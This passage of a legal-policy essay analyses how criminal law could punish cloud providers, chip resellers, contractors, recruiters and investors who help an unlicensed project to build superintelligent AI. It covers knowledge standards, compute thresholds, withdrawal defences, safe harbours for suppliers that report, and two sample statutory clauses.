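A facilitation offence would allow courts to convict an indifferent seller of a lesser crime than the founder's. It would also help prosecutors in plea bargaining, since a contractor charged as an accomplice might plead guilty to facilitation and testify against the founder. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the developer was breaking the ban, which may depend on expert evidence about what a model can do.

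With a direct supply offence, prosecutors could charge a supplier before anyone knew whether the model worked. But if the clause defined the forbidden supply too loosely, it would criminalise lawful traders. The drafter should also exclude accomplice liability for the supply offence itself. Otherwise, a chip designer that sold to a reseller it knew was breaking the law could be guilty of helping the reseller to supply, even if it knew nothing about the developer.

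### What the supplier must know

A clause that requires purpose will add little to accomplice law. A knowledge standard would be enough to convict the contractor in the invented case. New York's "believing it probable" standard would make suppliers turn away some innocent customers, and a recklessness standard would make them turn away far more. Under recklessness, a cloud provider that put the chance of a crime at 20 per cent for each of ten customers might have to investigate or drop all ten, though about eight would be innocent.

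The drafter can set a different standard for each fact. It seems fair to require that the supplier knew the developer's aim, but only that it had "reasonable cause to believe" the developer had no licence, since a licence is easy to check.

The clause should make liability depend on whether the supplier knew that the developer *was trying to build* a superintelligent system, because hardly anyone could know that the system *would be* superintelligent.

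### Facts a supplier can check

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. They would have preferred to limit what a system can do, but chose to limit computation because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They point to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

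The draft treaty also assumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is aiming at ASI. An American legislator could not safely copy that presumption into a criminal statute. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a judge may not tell jurors that the law presumes a defendant's intent, because the prosecutor has to prove it. The legislator could get nearly the same result by making the unlicensed run itself an offence, whatever its purpose.

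Any compute threshold will go out of date. According to research that Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take about 4 × 10^23 in three years. The regulator therefore needs power to lower the threshold. The draft treaty would let the head of its technical body do this immediately for 30 days. That would be harsh if the penalty were prison, because a provider could become a criminal overnight over a contract it signed a year earlier. A new threshold should therefore apply only after a notice period.

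A threshold of 10^25 would also miss a developer who downloads an existing model and trains it further, which may take far less computation than building one from scratch. The draft treaty sets a separate limit of 10^23 for such further training.

Builders and landlords cannot count operations, but they can read an electricity meter. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a Sanders bill from March, would halt construction of AI data centres. It covers sites that draw more than 20 megawatts and either deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or use liquid cooling. A drafter could use such figures to decide which landlords have to ask questions, though they do not distinguish a secret ASI project from a lawful one. The 10,000 chips in the invented case would need roughly 15 megawatts, so on their own they would fall below the 20-megawatt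 figure. (The bill also covers any site used to develop AI "at scale", to which it attaches no number.)

### Leaving out ordinary goods

A clause that forbids help "in any way" would cover even a project's caterer unless a judge read it narrowly. It would be better to list what the clause covers, such as AI chips, rented compute, data labelling, recruitment and finance, and to leave out food and office equipment. Electricity is a harder case because every large project needs it. But utilities generally have to serve everyone and know almost nothing about what a customer is computing, so a duty to report very large new loads would suit them better than a criminal offence.

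A minimum quantity would protect small buyers and the shops that serve them. The draft treaty would let anyone keep up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Even at full speed, they would take two years to reach 10^24 operations. The reseller in the invented case sold 25 times as many chips. Buyers could split their orders, so the clause should count a supplier's total sales to a customer and its affiliates.

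The treaty would also let officials authorise large runs for purposes they consider safe, including medical technology and self-driving vehicles. The developer in the invented case pretended to do this kind of work. The exemption should therefore depend on a certificate the supplier can verify, not on what the customer writes on an order form.

### Punishing companies and their staff

The "corporate death penalty" in the American proposal would force a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). That penalty might suit a company that exists only to build a banned system. It makes much less sense for a cloud provider that also serves hospitals and banks, and a prosecutor might not charge such a provider because of the consequences. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after its 2002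 conviction for destroying documents about its client Enron. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction three years later, too late to save the firm.

Fines based on total turnover can also be out of proportion to a supplier's part in the crime. Under ControlAI's draft, a company with a turnover of $100 billion could face a fine of $10 billion over a contract worth $65 million, roughly what the invented developer would pay for its chips. A fine of several times the revenue from the banned project would remove the profit and still leave a large company able to operate. The court could also ban the company from serving AI developers for some years.

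Staff need a different rule. The engineer in the invented case would probably have kept maintaining the machines after he warned his director. Under a clause that required only reasonable cause to believe, he would be easier to convict than anyone else at the company, because he had put his suspicions in writing. The clause should therefore apply only to people with authority to begin or end the supply. ControlAI's draft instead makes every contributor potentially guilty and has the judge consider each offender's role, seniority and cooperation at sentencing, which is too late to spare the engineer a trial.

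### How a supplier can withdraw

Under section 2.06(6)(c) of the Model Penal Code, an accomplice escapes liability if he ends his help before the crime and either undoes all the effect of that help or makes a proper effort to prevent the crime, such as warning the police in time. The Hawaii Revised Statutes follow the Code closely in *Liability for conduct of another; exemption from complicity*.

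*The State of New Hampshire v. Paul Formella* (Supreme Court of New Hampshire, 2008) shows what an accomplice must do to withdraw. Formella, a high school student, agreed to be a lookout while other students stole mathematics exams. He changed his mind and left the building without telling them. The court upheld his conviction because the thieves still believed that someone was watching the corridor. He did not have to stop the theft, but he had to let them know he had withdrawn while they still had time to reconsider.

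A lookout may be able to withdraw by telling the principal, but someone who has handed over equipment must do more. A concurring judge quoted the Code's commentary on a helper who supplies weapons, which says that "what is important is that he get back the arms". The English case *R v Becerra* (1975) had a similar result. Becerra gave a fellow burglar a knife, and when a neighbour appeared he called out that they should go and jumped through a window. The other man killed the neighbour with the knife, and the Court of Appeal upheld Becerra's conviction for murder.

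A reseller that has shipped 400 chips is in Becerra's position. The buyer owns the chips and is unlikely to return them, and the seller usually cannot switch them off. The investor cannot recover money the company has spent, and the contractor cannot undo what the model has learned from her graders.

A cloud provider has more control, but prepaid contracts make it hard to use. Customers often reserve chips for a year or more and pay part of the price in advance. If the provider ends the contract early, it may have to refund the unused part of that payment, which the developer can spend on chips elsewhere. Deleting the saved copies of the model might undo the provider's help if the developer has no other copies, but it would also destroy evidence. In practice, most suppliers would have to warn the authorities.

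The warning has to come early enough. Under another section of the Hawaii Revised Statutes, which covers people who abandon a planned crime, a warning is timely only if it would give authorities who act on it reasonably a chance to prevent the crime. A call on day 89 of a 90-day training run might fail that test, because officials would need time to work out what the model was.

The wording of the main offence can accidentally remove the withdrawal defence. If the developer commits the crime only when a superintelligent system exists, a supplier can withdraw until almost the last day of training. ControlAI's draft makes it a crime to engage in activities designed to develop such a system, so the developer commits the offence on the first day of that work. A provider that discovered the project on day 20, kept supplying it for a week and then reported it could not have withdrawn before the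 crime was committed.

Some states add conditions. In New York, an accomplice must have made a substantial effort to prevent the crime, and people charged with facilitation have a separate defence, according to Casemine's *N.Y. Penal Law § 40.10*. The accomplice's defence fails if he withdrew partly because the risk of detection had grown, according to FindLaw's *New York Consolidated Laws, Penal Law*. A provider that reported its customer the day after an inspector's letter arrived would probably lose the defence. Connecticut's rule is stricter. The accomplice must undo all the effect of his help and voluntarily give up the criminal purpose, according to Justia's *2018 Connecticut General Statutes* (2018).

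Federal law has no general statute on withdrawal by accomplices, and courts have not settled whether withdrawal is a defence to aiding a federal crime, so a federal ban would need its own rule.

### A safe harbour for suppliers that report

A ban could include a safe harbour, a rule that protects suppliers from prosecution if they follow set steps. A supplier would qualify if it reported a customer to the regulator within 72 hours of a manager first suspecting a banned project, suspended the service, and kept the customer's saved models and the supplier's own records. It would also give up its income from those 72 hours, about $2 million for 10,000 chips at $3 an hour each.

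The supplier should report to the regulator before suspending the service, because if the machines stop without explanation, the developer may guess why and move its latest copy of the model to another company. The regulator should then choose when to suspend the service, with a deadline of perhaps two days. The supplier should not be criminally liable for keeping the machines running in the meantime.

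The safe harbour would also have to protect suppliers from lawsuits. If the suspicion proves wrong, an honest customer may have lost weeks of work and will want damages. American law already protects banks that report suspicious transactions from claims by their customers. If that seems too hard on the customer, the law could require the government to pay compensation, which would also give officials a reason to decide quickly.

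The safe harbour should exclude anyone who wanted the project to succeed and any supplier that already knew it was under investigation. Otherwise, a supplier's motive for reporting should not matter, because a provider that reports out of fear of prison still tells the government where the training run is.

ControlAI's draft contains parts of such a scheme. The home secretary would have to make rules reducing the liability of people who, before they are under investigation themselves, give information that materially assists in detecting or prosecuting someone else's offence. A separate scheme would give whistleblowers immunity "from prosecution under this Part" if they acted in good faith and took reasonable steps to prevent breaches. But that wording is in Part 4 and the offence of facilitating development is in Part 2, so the immunity, read literally, would not cover the offence that suppliers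 have most reason to fear.

Immunity for providers that report would let a guilty provider escape punishment by turning in its customer. That may be worth accepting if the alternative is that nobody reports. A provider that waits ten days to report should get a lighter sentence rather than immunity, because otherwise it could keep selling until it became nervous and still escape punishment.

### Two sample clauses

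The narrow clause below relies on what the supplier knew about the project's aim.

> A person commits an offence if he provides AI chips, computing services, labour, staff or money to a project that he knows is trying to develop artificial superintelligence, and the help contributes substantially to the project. The maximum penalty is seven years in prison.

The broad clause assumes that Congress has created a licence for large training runs, like the charter in the American bill.

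> A person commits an offence if he provides AI chips, computing services, labour, staff or money to anyone carrying out an unlicensed training run of more than 10^25 operations, and has reasonable cause to believe that they are doing so. The maximum penalty is two years in prison.

The table applies both to the invented case, where the developer had no licence and the run used about 3 × 10^25 operations.

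| Supplier | Narrow clause | Broad clause |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Guilty only if the jury finds that the sales director knew the customer's aim or was wilfully blind to it | Guilty from day 20, when its engineer reported one very large training job |
| Chip reseller | Not guilty, because the clerk knew nothing about the project | Probably not guilty, because 400 chips do not suggest a run of that size |
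| Contractor | Guilty from the phone call, if the jury believes the head of training | Probably guilty from the phone call |
| Recruiter | Guilty over the four researchers who joined | Guilty over the same four |
| Investor | Probably not guilty, unless the founder told her more | Possibly guilty |

The clauses differ mainly in how they treat the cloud provider. Under the narrow clause, its lawyer could argue that the director expected an ordinary language model. That would not be a defence under the broad clause, because an ordinary model of that size would also need a licence.

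The investor's position depends on how much compute her money could buy, which she may never have worked out. At $3 per chip-hour and 40 per cent utilisation, $50 million buys about 2.4 × 10^25 operations. A jury might think that an investor putting that much into an AI company she wanted to see "past human level" should have asked about a licence. Her lawyer would reply that the company would also spend money on salaries and offices.

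The threshold largely protects the reseller from liability. If Congress adopted the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations, 400 chips at 35 per cent utilisation could reach it in less than three months. An order for that many chips from an accounting department might then give a reasonable clerk cause to suspect an unlicensed run.

A legislature could enact both clauses, with the longer sentence for people who knew what they were helping and the shorter one for managers who failed to make an easy check. Neither clause would cover the recruiter's approach to the two researchers who refused, which would need a separate solicitation offence.

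### Objections to supplier liability

Critics of such clauses expect suppliers to refuse lawful customers. Banks have reacted this way to laws on money laundering. In 2013 Barclays decided to close the accounts of many money-transfer firms, including Dahabshiil, which carried much of the money that Somalis abroad sent home. Dahabshiil had to go to court to keep its account open temporarily. A cloud company might likewise decide that a small AI laboratory is not worth the risk. A public register of licences would help, because a supplier that checked it would have a complete defence to a charge under the broad clause. The threshold would also exclude most customers, since few of them rent thousands of chips for months. The draft treaty's monitoring threshold of 10^22 operations would affect many more, including some university groups.

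Another complaint is that superintelligence has no agreed test, and American courts can strike down a criminal law that does not tell people what it forbids. Sanders and Casar changed their definition within three weeks of publishing it, and a sales manager would find the term even harder to define. The broad clause avoids this problem because a supplier can check a computation figure and a licence, but it punishes help with some harmless models and misses dangerous ones that take less computation. The narrow clause keeps the uncertain term, but a supplier who knows that the developer is trying to build superintelligence is less likely to be surprised by a charge.

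Cloud companies may also object that detecting crime is the government's job, but banks, pharmacies and gun dealers already have to check their customers. Their stronger objection is that customers will not trust a provider that spies on them. A clause could limit the checks to what the provider already records for billing and maintenance, and say that it never has to open a customer's files. ControlAI's draft restricts the government's use of reported information to enforcing the ban. It also requires any provider of a designated resource to report a mere suspicion, which could produce too many reports. American banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in 2023, far more than investigators could follow up. The draft would require officials to publish guidance on what counts as a warning sign, and good guidance would matter more than the penalty for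 failing to report.

Supply could move abroad. The British government rejected a proposal by members of the House of Lords for emergency powers to shut down data centres, saying that blocking access would not stop people developing or misusing AI elsewhere (Mondaq, 2026). Scher and colleagues, who favour a halt, estimate that an American pause alone might buy about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A British clause would therefore do little more than stop British suppliers from helping. An American one would matter more, because American companies design most of the leading AI chips and American export law already applies to those chips abroad.

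The data-centre bill contains one possible response. It would ban exports of computing hardware for large-scale AI to countries without comparable laws. But those laws would have to guarantee, among other things, union jobs in data centres and no increase in consumers' electricity bills, so hardly any country would qualify. A drafter could keep the export ban but require only that the country bans ASI. Some of the industry might support this. According to the bill's findings, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would back a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said something similar about other countries.

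Supporters of supplier liability argue that the law should concentrate on the few companies that control what every large project needs. The draft treaty relies on this argument, because AI chips are expensive, specialised and come from a concentrated supply chain. It is a good argument for making those companies keep registers and check licences, but a weaker one for prosecuting them, because the foundries and chip designers, where the supply chain is most concentrated, know the least about who will train what. Criminal liability is more useful against the much larger number of suppliers that deal with the developer directly.

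Concentration also matters less for chips that have already been sold. The draft treaty would require governments to find them and bring them under monitoring, which no supplier clause could do. A developer that already owns 10,000 chips and the building that houses them needs no cloud provider or reseller, so a supplier clause would affect it only through the people who staff, finance and repair the project.
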